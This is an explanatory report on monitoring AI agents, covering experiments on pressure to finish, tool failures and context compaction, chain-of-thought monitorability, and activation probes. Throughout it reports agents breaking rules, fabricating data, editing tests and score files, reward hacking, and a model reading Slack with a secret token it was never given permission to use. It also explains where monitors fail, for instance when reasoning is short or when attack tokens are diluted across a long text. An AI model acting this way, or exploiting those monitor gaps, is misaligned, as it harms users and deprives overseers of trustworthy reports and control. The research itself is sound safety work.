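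The researchers ran each task twice. In the "persistence" version, they told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. They also varied whether the rule appeared in the user's instruction or only in an internal document. The averages for 12 open models were as follows.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
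|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Violations rose in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, but violation rates varied widely between models. With persistence and the rule in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

Persistence also nearly doubled the typical number of tool calls, which gave agents more chances to commit violations and could again explain part of the effect. But half of the added violations occurred before the harness first sent the agent back. When the harness sent only a neutral marker after each stop, violations did not differ significantly from the runs without persistence in 23 of the 24 combinations. The wording of the instruction therefore seems to matter more than the extra turns.

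The agents had almost always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The position of the rule mattered more than persistence, so a firm could probably prevent many violations by copying the important rules from its manuals into the agent's instructions.

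An instruction to finish can also affect whether an agent admits what it did. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave research agents tasks that they could not complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with column headings but no data. Removing the prompt's explicit pressure to complete the task cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents made up data just as often, but they disclosed it more often, which is a considerable gain for a firm that reads mainly output text.

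### Five conditions that a trace can supply

The table lists conditions, based on these results, that a harness can compute during a run. Default logs usually contain the token counts and error types, but the conditions in the last three rows also require the text of instructions and messages.

| Condition | How to compute it | Evidence that it precedes misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive failures | Count failed test runs or tool calls since the last success | Mixed |
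| Remaining tokens or time | Subtract use from the cap, then divide by the cap; also divide the remainder by the average cost of an attempt | Weak |
| Contradictory requirements | Flag a test that keeps failing after different edits, then compare it with the specification | Strong for 2025 coding models, unclear for newer ones |
| Context dropped | Record each shortening of the context and search the new context for every standing rule | Strong in a constructed test, weak in coding sessions |
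| Instructions that forbid admitting failure | Search prompts for orders not to stop, count automatic restarts, and check whether the agent has a way to report failure | Strongest of the five, though it varies by model |

The evidence on consecutive failures is mixed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues told three open models that a fix had failed for the Nth time, with N ranging from 1 to 20. The task-badness reading rose until about the tenth failure and then levelled off. The running time stated in the same message made no comparable difference, so larger numbers alone did not explain the rise. In ImpossibleBench, however, repeated submissions with feedback raised actual cheating by only five points.

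*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents fabricated results less often when they retried failing calls more. Agents that retried at most once fabricated a result in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried three or more times did so in 7.0% and reported the failure honestly in 82.2%. An agent that retries has usually noticed that something is wrong. Most fabrication followed partial or misleading data, which an agent can mistake for a complete answer, whereas a message denying access is hard to misread. Counting error messages would miss the cases with partial or misleading data, so a firm should also log whether a result is complete, for instance by comparing the rows returned with the rows expected.

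Most of the evidence on budgets is about whether agents succeed at their tasks. PropensityBench included messages about deadlines and scarce resources, but it combined them with a tool that never worked. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) imposed real token caps on coding agents but did not count cheating. The caps changed how many repairs succeeded and made the results about 1.5 times as variable, but telling agents about the cap had no more effect than a placebo sentence.

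A firm should still log the remaining budget, because it limits what the agent can do next. The agent's own forecast may be a poor substitute. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget at each step and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents were not reliably better at this (r ≈ 0.35).

When a long run no longer fits in the model's input, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) warns that a summary can silently delete a standing rule and proposes "pinning" such rules so that they survive compaction. Software faults can also remove context, as when a bug in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code dropped the agent's earlier reasoning.

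In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents across five models exceeded their authority in 87% of runs when a summary of their context omitted the rules, and in none when they had the full context or a summary that kept the rules. The effect is much less certain in the coding sessions that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined. Among the rules that became relevant again after compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.28). Another 24 dropped rules never became relevant again. Logging the loss of a particular rule is therefore more useful than logging every compaction.

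*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) audited nine prompts from production frameworks and found that none specified what an agent should do when a tool fails. In 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents asserted a value they did not have or invented a reason for withholding one. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. It also left a fixed marker in the agent's answer that a simple text search can find.

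Softer wording in the instructions may not be enough to prevent fabrication. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software that could not be configured correctly. They fabricated a missing component in all 24 runs where they were told to make the tests pass, and in all 24 where they were told only to report whether the tests passed. A firm that gives agents the option to report failure should therefore check that they use it.

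### A coding agent with 8% of its budget left

Suppose an agent has 500,000 tokens to repair a function that rounds invoice totals. It uses 60,000 to read the code and 80,000 on each attempt. After its fifth failed test run, it has 40,000 left, which is 8% of the budget and half of what another attempt would use.

The number of failing tests over the five runs was 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The last test requires 12.345 to become 12.34, but the specification says to round halves up, which gives 12.35. Before the next model call, the harness writes this record:

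| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run, step, model version, harness version | Identifiers for this run |
| Consecutive failed test runs | 5 |
| Failing tests in each run | 6, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Same test failing in last three runs | Yes |
| Tokens left | 40,000 (8%) |
| Further attempts affordable | 0.5 |
| Suspected contradiction | Specification gives 12.35, test requires 12.34 |
| Context shortened | Once; all standing rules still present |
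| Instruction to continue | "Keep working until all tests pass" |
| Way to report failure | None |
| Test files changed | No |
| Response | Allow failure report; send to a person |

The harness can fill in most of these fields by counting, subtracting or searching text. For the suspected contradiction, a language model can compare a test with the specification once the test has failed three times, and quote the two values that disagree. This comparison may be wrong, so the record should keep the passages from both the test and the specification for a reviewer.

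The harness then removes the instruction to keep working and tells the agent that "unable to complete" is an acceptable result. It asks the agent to name the failing test and describe what it tried. 40,000 tokens should be more than enough for this. The harness also makes the test files read-only, in case the agent tries another repair.

More budget would be a poor response here because the last two attempts made no progress. If the number of failing tests had fallen from 9 to 7, 4, 2 and then 1, and the remaining test had matched the specification, another 160,000 tokens would have allowed two more attempts with a reasonable chance of success. Here, someone has to decide whether the test or the specification is right, so the harness sends the task to a reviewer. It includes the two conflicting values so that the reviewer does not have to reconstruct five attempts.

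The five failures and the 8% are example values, not thresholds established by the experiments. A firm would have to set its own thresholds from past runs and recheck them when it changes models. The handover option had a weak effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which is a good reason to test the response as well as the trigger.

### From a class of runs to a single run

A condition that makes misbehaviour more likely across many runs does not show whether an agent misbehaved in any one of them. Suppose a firm had 1,000 runs with an instruction to keep going and 1,000 without, all with the rule in a document and with violations at the rates found in Unfinished-Bench. If the firm treated the instruction as an alarm, it would flag 436 of the 758 runs with violations, a detection rate of 58%. It would also flag 564 of the 1,242 runs without violations, a false-alarm rate of 45%. The AUROC would be about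 0.56, barely better than guessing, even though the instruction clearly increased violations.

Ordinary work would produce an even larger share of false alarms, because most tasks have an honest solution. If agents misbehaved in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary runs and a condition made misbehavior ten times as likely, 99 of every 100 runs flagged for that condition would still be harmless. Combining several conditions might help, but the experiments mostly varied them separately, so they give no basis for adding the effects together.

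For this reason, a firm should use conditions such as failing tests and deadlines mainly to trigger responses that do no harm if the agent is behaving honestly. An agent that is working properly loses little by being allowed to report failure, and a read-only test file does not prevent a legitimate repair. Before blocking the agent or treating its work as fraudulent, the firm needs evidence of what the agent did, such as a changed test or a payment made without a second signature.

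The exception is when a person has confirmed that the rounding test contradicts the specification. If the agent's sixth test run then passes, the pass alone shows that either the program violates the specification or someone changed the test.

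## Monitoring the model's written reasoning

An agent that is about to tamper with a test often writes down its plan first. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) describes a reasoning model in training that had to make all the tests pass in partly finished software. The agent often stated its plan to subvert the tests openly, in words such as "Let's hack". Another model, GPT-4o, checked its work for these attempts and caught far more of them when it received the agent's chain of thought along with its actions than when it received the actions alone.

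That result concerned one kind of cheating by one generation of models. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's account of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the monitoring model and the agent, because a stronger monitor extracts more information from the same text and some agents write reasoning that is harder to interpret.

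Monitorability is different from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning accurately explains how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can help a monitor without being faithful, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes. For example, if the invoice agent wrote that the receipt lookup failed twice and then gave a false reason for approving the payment, the monitor would still learn about the failed lookups.

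### Three kinds of test

The suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each one, an agent does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the agent did.

Intervention tests change one thing in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor detects that the change influenced the result. Suppose the invoice agent approves 40 of 100 doubtful invoices, but 70 of 100 when the file includes a manager's note praising the supplier. The note clearly has an effect, but nobody knows which approvals it caused, since many of the 70 would have happened anyway.

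MonitorBench, a separate benchmark, corrects for this with a score that *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) sets out. In the invoice example, the note must account for at least 30 of the 70 approvals, or 43%. The score compares that minimum with the share of approvals that the monitor attributes to the note:

score = min(share attributed to the note ÷ 0.43, 1)

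A monitor that attributes 15 of the 70 approvals to the note scores 0.5, and one that attributes 30 scores 1. A monitor that attributes all 70 to the note also scores 1, so this score doesn't penalise false alarms.

Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor must work out which steps the agent took. These tests don't require the agent to misbehave, so they can be used with models that rarely do. OpenAI considers it an open question how well tests on harmless behaviour predict failures in real use.

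In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts a property of the result that a grader can check separately, such as whether a coding agent cheated on an impossible task like those in ImpossibleBench.

The researchers give the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or all of these. Comparing the three versions shows how much the reasoning adds.

### How the score works

OpenAI's main metric is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of a monitor's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves alone, so

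g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier ten-run invoice example, the monitor's g-mean² is about 0.44 (0.5 × 0.875) at a threshold of 0.65 and about 0.88 (1 × 0.875) at a threshold of 0.55.

A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and so does one that flags none. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading because if one run in 100 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

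G-mean² does not account for how rare misbehaviour is. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.81, and so does one with rates of 82% and 1%. On 10,000 harmless runs, the first would raise 1,000 false alarms and the second 100. The metric is useful for comparing models, but a company also needs both underlying rates to know how many alarms its staff would have to review.

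### Longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. The clearest exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can recognise reasoning about pleasing the user. Monitorability on that test was very low.

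Monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer, so the researchers tried asking the agent follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The agent's original reasoning stayed in its context. The questions helped most when the agent had reasoned only briefly, and repeating them helped further. Monitors gained less when they saw the agent's new answers but not its new reasoning. A company could limit the cost by using this method only on suspicious runs. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

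Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could plausibly make reasoning less informative. A limit on tokens, for instance, encourages shorter reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. OpenAI acknowledges that these two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training.

Size matters because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its work in the activations. To test this, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. They gave all the models the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal capability.

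In OpenAI's comparisons, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited to mathematics, science and coding, and the researchers trained each model only once. One mid-sized model did not fit the trend.

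The monitor can also fail. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six small open models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a professor's supposed answer. In one example, the model stated that it was relying on a cue, but the monitor accepted this as reasonable. The more common problem was oversensitivity, which reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B. This figure is only a rough estimate of the share of false alarms. It multiplies how often the monitor raised a flag by how often the model kept its original answer, which would give the actual share only if the two were unrelated.

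OpenAI's results suggest that better monitors can reduce such errors. More capable monitors generally did better, as did reasoning models that put more effort into the task. Performance improved faster with added effort when the monitor could see the agent's reasoning.

### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

OpenAI uses this method on its own agents. It first monitored many of its large training runs and its employees' use of its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by September 2026 internal monitoring covered all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, including training and evaluations. The monitor receives the model's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and their results.

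The monitor sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories and rates its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan. So far, the monitor has assigned level 4 only by mistake or in artificial tests. The system also gives each problem a priority and immediately alerts the security team to those with the highest priority.

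OpenAI estimated how many flags Astra would produce by using 54,218 past internal coding tasks. It removed the final turn of each conversation and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Another model simulated the results of their tool calls.

| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
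| 4 | None | None |

At Astra's rates, a company running 10,000 similar tasks a day would receive about 1,360 low-severity flags and six serious ones. Its staff could investigate the six, but they would probably have to track most of the others only in aggregate. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation permitted this.

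The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When OpenAI showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one, it picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI reported a similar comparison for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in an addition to the system card on 22 September. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks.

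OpenAI now also monitors all tool-using work that Astra does for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no figure. Stricter requirements can also delay work. When OpenAI tightened security and expanded its monitoring of reasoning in August 2026, a significant number of workloads remained paused until they met the new standard.

Codex also has a check called Auto-review, in which another model assesses certain commands and can block them before they run. An invoice system could use a similar check before each payment and do the slower review of the full trace afterwards.

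### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Astra was also less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models the December 2025 tests and some newer ones, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

| What the monitor received, besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
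| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, including the impossible coding tasks. This fits the December finding that longer reasoning helps a monitor and suggests that more reasoning effort would recover some of the loss.

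Astra also relies less on writing out its steps. When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in text, Astra could still do many more tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off completely.

Length did not explain everything, because the models also worded their reasoning differently. In short reasoning about the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

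In a health test, introducing a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but the grounds in its written reasoning seemed independent of that opinion. Such an influence can be hard to find in any one run. If an opinion raised the share of runs that recommend a treatment from 60% to 70%, it might account for only one in seven of those recommendations, and the reasons stated for the other six could be entirely genuine.

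Astra's final answers in this test mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so monitors without access to the reasoning did better. OpenAI considers this a real improvement, but it attributes some of Astra's other gains on actions and outputs to the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score in the table therefore overstates the progress.

Astra's lower monitorability also makes the flag counts harder to interpret, because a monitor may raise fewer flags even when the model misbehaves just as often. The effect is probably smaller for serious flags, because actions such as using a stolen token are visible without the reasoning. Direct tests of behaviour give mixed evidence. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into a forbidden server in 59.6% of runs and Astra never did. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out malicious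 actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions did not mention internet access.

A model's written reasoning can become even less informative when training penalises its content or when the model has instructions to avoid detection. If the decline continues in future models, OpenAI expects to have much less confidence in its current monitoring soon. It is investigating alternatives that read the model's activations.

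Model design could add to the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until a model's reasoning no longer appears in text at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

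### What a model can put into words

Even a model with no tendency to conceal anything can leave out part of what determined its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which internal representations a model can report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the desperation experiments.

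Their technique, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens, which ignores the changes that later layers would normally make to the activations. The Jacobian lens accounts for those changes by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the activations at the last layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the list of activations for token t at layer l, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so it reflects what an activation generally makes the model likely to write, now or later. Multiplying the activations by J(l) and then by the final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the model is ready to use.

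The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. To test whether the J-space affects what a model reports, they split the representations of various concepts into a part inside it and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. At every token, they replaced either the inside or the outside part of its choice's representation with the corresponding part for another option. The new option was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part, and in 5% when they swapped the outside part, scaled to the same strength.

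The J-space can also hold a reasoning step that the model never writes. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8" without mentioning a spider. "Spider" appears in the J-space, though, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. A monitor that read only the text would miss the intermediate step, even though the model had it in a form it could have reported.

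Some information affects the output without entering the J-space. The researchers showed Claude text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been using the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length directly, numbers appeared, and changing them changed Claude's answer but not where it broke its lines.

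This suggests a limit to the follow-up questions OpenAI tried. A question can bring information into a form the model can report, but the new answer may not describe the process that produced the original behaviour. If an invoice agent approved payments partly because of an invoice's layout, asking it why might produce a sensible explanation that had little to do with the decision.

A concept can also appear in the J-space without driving what the agent does, so a suspicious word there doesn't prove that the agent is acting on it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space whether Claude was naming the language or continuing the text. Replacing it with "French" made Claude name the wrong language, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

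The technique can still give a monitor useful leads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. The model instead edited the score file, and "manipulation" appeared in the J-space as it wrote the false values. A monitor could have caught the edit from the trace alone, but the word helps to distinguish deliberate falsification from a mistake. One case is not enough to tell how often the same word appears during honest work.

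The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic has released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, so a company that runs such a model can try the lens on its own agents.

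## Activation probes, in research and in Gemini

Researchers train a probe on examples, so they can build one for any property they can label, as long as the model's activations carry information about it. This includes properties that the Jacobian lens cannot report because no single token expresses them, such as "approved the invoice without seeing the receipt".

### From labelled examples to a score

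To build a probe for the skipped receipt check, a firm would collect runs in which the agent approved an invoice after a failed lookup, and runs in which it passed the invoice to a person. For each run, the firm would save the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the model.

The examples largely determine what the probe detects. If every skipped check followed a timeout and no honest run contained a timeout, the probe could get a perfect score just by detecting timeouts. The honest examples should therefore include runs in which a lookup failed and the agent handled it properly. Researchers call such look-alikes hard negatives.

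A linear probe computes a score at each token:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the token's list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means to multiply the matching numbers and add the products. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the score z into a probability. If w is (0.5, −1), h is (4, 1) and b is −0.5, then z is 0.5 and the probability is 62%.

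Training gradually adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. If p is the probability the probe assigns to the property, the penalty is −ln p for an example that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't. With p at 62%, the penalty is 0.47 if the agent did skip the check and 0.97 if it didn't. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w directly to the average activations of examples with the property minus the average of those without it. Anthropic built its emotion vectors in much the same way.

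### Combining the scores over a long text

A monitor usually needs one score for a whole text, and how it combines the token scores can matter as much as the weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining them on Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

The table shows the results of applying simplified versions of the main methods to a made-up example. Ordinary tokens score −2, and an attack consists of ten consecutive tokens that score +6. The short prompt has ten ordinary tokens besides the attack, and the long prompt has 900,000. The last column is for a harmless long prompt in which one token happens to score +6. A result above 0 raises an alarm.

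| Method | How it combines token scores | Short attack | Long attack | Harmless, one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all scores | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Moving average | Averages each score with the running value, then takes the highest value | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | Averages all scores, giving some tokens more weight | 5.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax | Takes the highest score | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
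| Max of rolling means | Takes a weighted average in every ten-token window, then the highest result | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

The mean misses the long attack because ordinary tokens swamp it. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ e^(q·h) (v·h) / Σ e^(q·h)

The sums run over all tokens. The probe learns two lists of weights, v to score each token and q to determine how much that score counts. In the example, each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. That is enough in the short prompt, but in the long one the ten attack tokens still have less than 0.2% of the total weight.

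Taking the maximum solves this problem but makes false alarms from stray tokens more likely. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, and tokens were independent, a 1,000-token prompt would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a million-token prompt a 63% chance. Rolling means are a compromise because a whole window's average score has to be high. A stray token could still cause a false alarm if it received a large attention weight, but the table is based on the assumption that it doesn't.

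### Why the extra computation is small

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe on one layer performs 3,584 multiplications per token. The model performs roughly one for each of its 9 billion parameters, which means the probe adds less than a millionth to the computation.

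By contrast, a language model that monitors another has to process the whole text itself. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the compute required if the two models are comparable.

Even an attention probe can score a growing text without reprocessing earlier tokens. The software keeps running totals of the two sums in the formula and adds each new token's contribution, so a monitor can update its score while an agent is still working.

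### Detecting reward hacking as a model writes

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tested whether activations could reveal reward hacking during generation in the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B.

The researchers trained several variants of each model by adding adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the model's behaviour. They trained a control variant on ordinary instructions and answers, and a "hack" variant on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the scoring rule on mostly harmless tasks. They trained four others on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacks.

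The monitor reads activations from the model's last four layers. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activations into about 8,000 features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier uses a compressed version of these features to estimate the probability of reward hacking at each token. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

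The researchers trained the monitor only on the control and hack variants, then compared its verdicts on all six with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. They report F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

| Share of hacks in training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
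| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor agreed with GPT-4o fairly well on the mixed variants, even though its training data included none of them. A firm that repeatedly fine-tunes one base model might therefore be able to reuse a probe. But the mixtures lie between the two variants in the training data, so this is an easy test. Oddly, Qwen's lowest score is on the hack variant that the monitor was trained on.

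F1 depends on how common hacks are, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If 90% of a variant's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. GPT-4o's judgements can also be wrong, and the scores measure only how closely the monitor agrees with them.

A more basic problem is that the training labels record which variant wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack. The classifier therefore learned to treat everything from the hack variant as hacking, including any honest answers. It may partly detect which adapter is running, whereas a company needs to detect occasional cheating by an agent whose weights don't change.

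The timing of the signal varied by model. Llama's reading was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's reading rose late in the variants with 5% or 10% hacks and was more even in those with higher shares of hacks. These patterns held whether the models reasoned for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens before answering.

An early alarm might therefore catch Llama's hacks but miss Qwen's. The published accuracy doesn't measure how well an early alarm would work, because the monitor averages over the complete reasoning before it decides. The monitor could still stop the model before the final answer, which for an agent would mean a warning before the next tool call.

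The reading also tended to be higher when the Llama and Falcon variants with 5% or 10% hacks reasoned before answering than when they answered directly. The difference was smaller or reversed in Qwen, and readings stayed low in the control variants. Wilhelm and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and doesn't show that longer reasoning is unsafe.

### The same readings inside an agent

An agent can tend to cheat but have no opportunity to do so. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) therefore tested the monitor on agents that choose actions step by step. They added actions such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task is complete to ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. They also used WebShop, a simulated online shop.

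The researchers tried to predict a risky action one step ahead by combining the monitor's reading with two other kinds of information. One was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible tokens. In the earlier invoice example, "approved" had a probability of 82% and "held" 18%, which gives an entropy of 0.47. At 99% and 1%, the entropy would be 0.06. The other was the decision context, which included the length of reasoning allowed, the agent's position in the task, its previous action and whether an exploit was available.

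A simple classifier predicted two outcomes for Qwen, "bad actions", which included invalid and counterproductive moves, and "exploits", which were explicit attempts to game the score. In the table, precision is the share of flagged steps that are risky, and the gain in average precision is the classifier's improvement over a random ranking. The last column shows how many of the risky steps a monitor would catch by flagging the 20% of steps ranked riskiest.

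| Prediction | Information used | AUROC | Gain in average precision | Risky steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activations | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | Activations, entropy and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activations | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activations and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
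| Exploit | Activations, entropy and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

With activations alone, the monitor was no better at catching bad actions than random flagging. When it flagged 20% of steps, it caught 19.7% of the bad ones, and flagging at random would catch about 20%. Adding entropy and context helped considerably, though the best result was still modest. The monitor was trained on reward hacks, so there was little reason to expect it to predict moves that were merely clumsy.

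For exploits, most of the performance came from activations. Adding entropy improved average precision slightly but lowered the other two measures, and adding context removed most of the gain. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that activations are not enough by themselves, which their results support clearly for bad actions but only weakly for exploits.

The exploit figures also pool all the Qwen variants, so some of the monitor's success may come from telling the variants apart. About three-quarters of the 184 exploits seem to come from the variant whose training data contained 50% hacks. Within that variant alone, activations reached an AUROC of 0.83 in one favourable setting, which suggests that they also carry some information about individual steps. But that result is based on only 39 exploits.

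The variants with the highest average readings did not cheat the most. Qwen's 50% variant had an average reading of 0.89 and chose the easy grader in 22.5% of its steps, while the pure hack variant averaged 0.97 and chose it in only 1.0%. The paper also gives an exploit rate of 45% for the 50% variant. That figure appears to count choices of the easy grader twice, since 22.5% fits the total of 184. Falcon's hack variant had an average reading of 0.999 and an exploit rate of 0.0%.

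A high reading may therefore indicate a tendency that the agent doesn't act on. The researchers also found no general rise in the reading just before a risky action. If a firm stopped its agent whenever the reading was high, it would stop a lot of harmless work. It would make more sense to combine the reading with a list of the actions available at that step, because a high reading is less worrying when the agent has no way to take a risky action, such as approving a payment.

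The researchers also steered the agents by subtracting a reward-hack direction from their activations. This reduced exploits in some mixed variants, so the direction probably has some influence on behaviour. The WebShop results add little evidence, because activations and entropy together predicted Qwen's bad purchases with an AUROC of 0.60, and there were only 30 such purchases.

### Long inputs in Gemini

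Google's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because harmless ones can look very similar. For example, a security student may ask how a famous breach worked, or a programmer may ask for a review of vulnerable code.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples. Most were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. Real prompts can be far longer, so the team built long test prompts by surrounding requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

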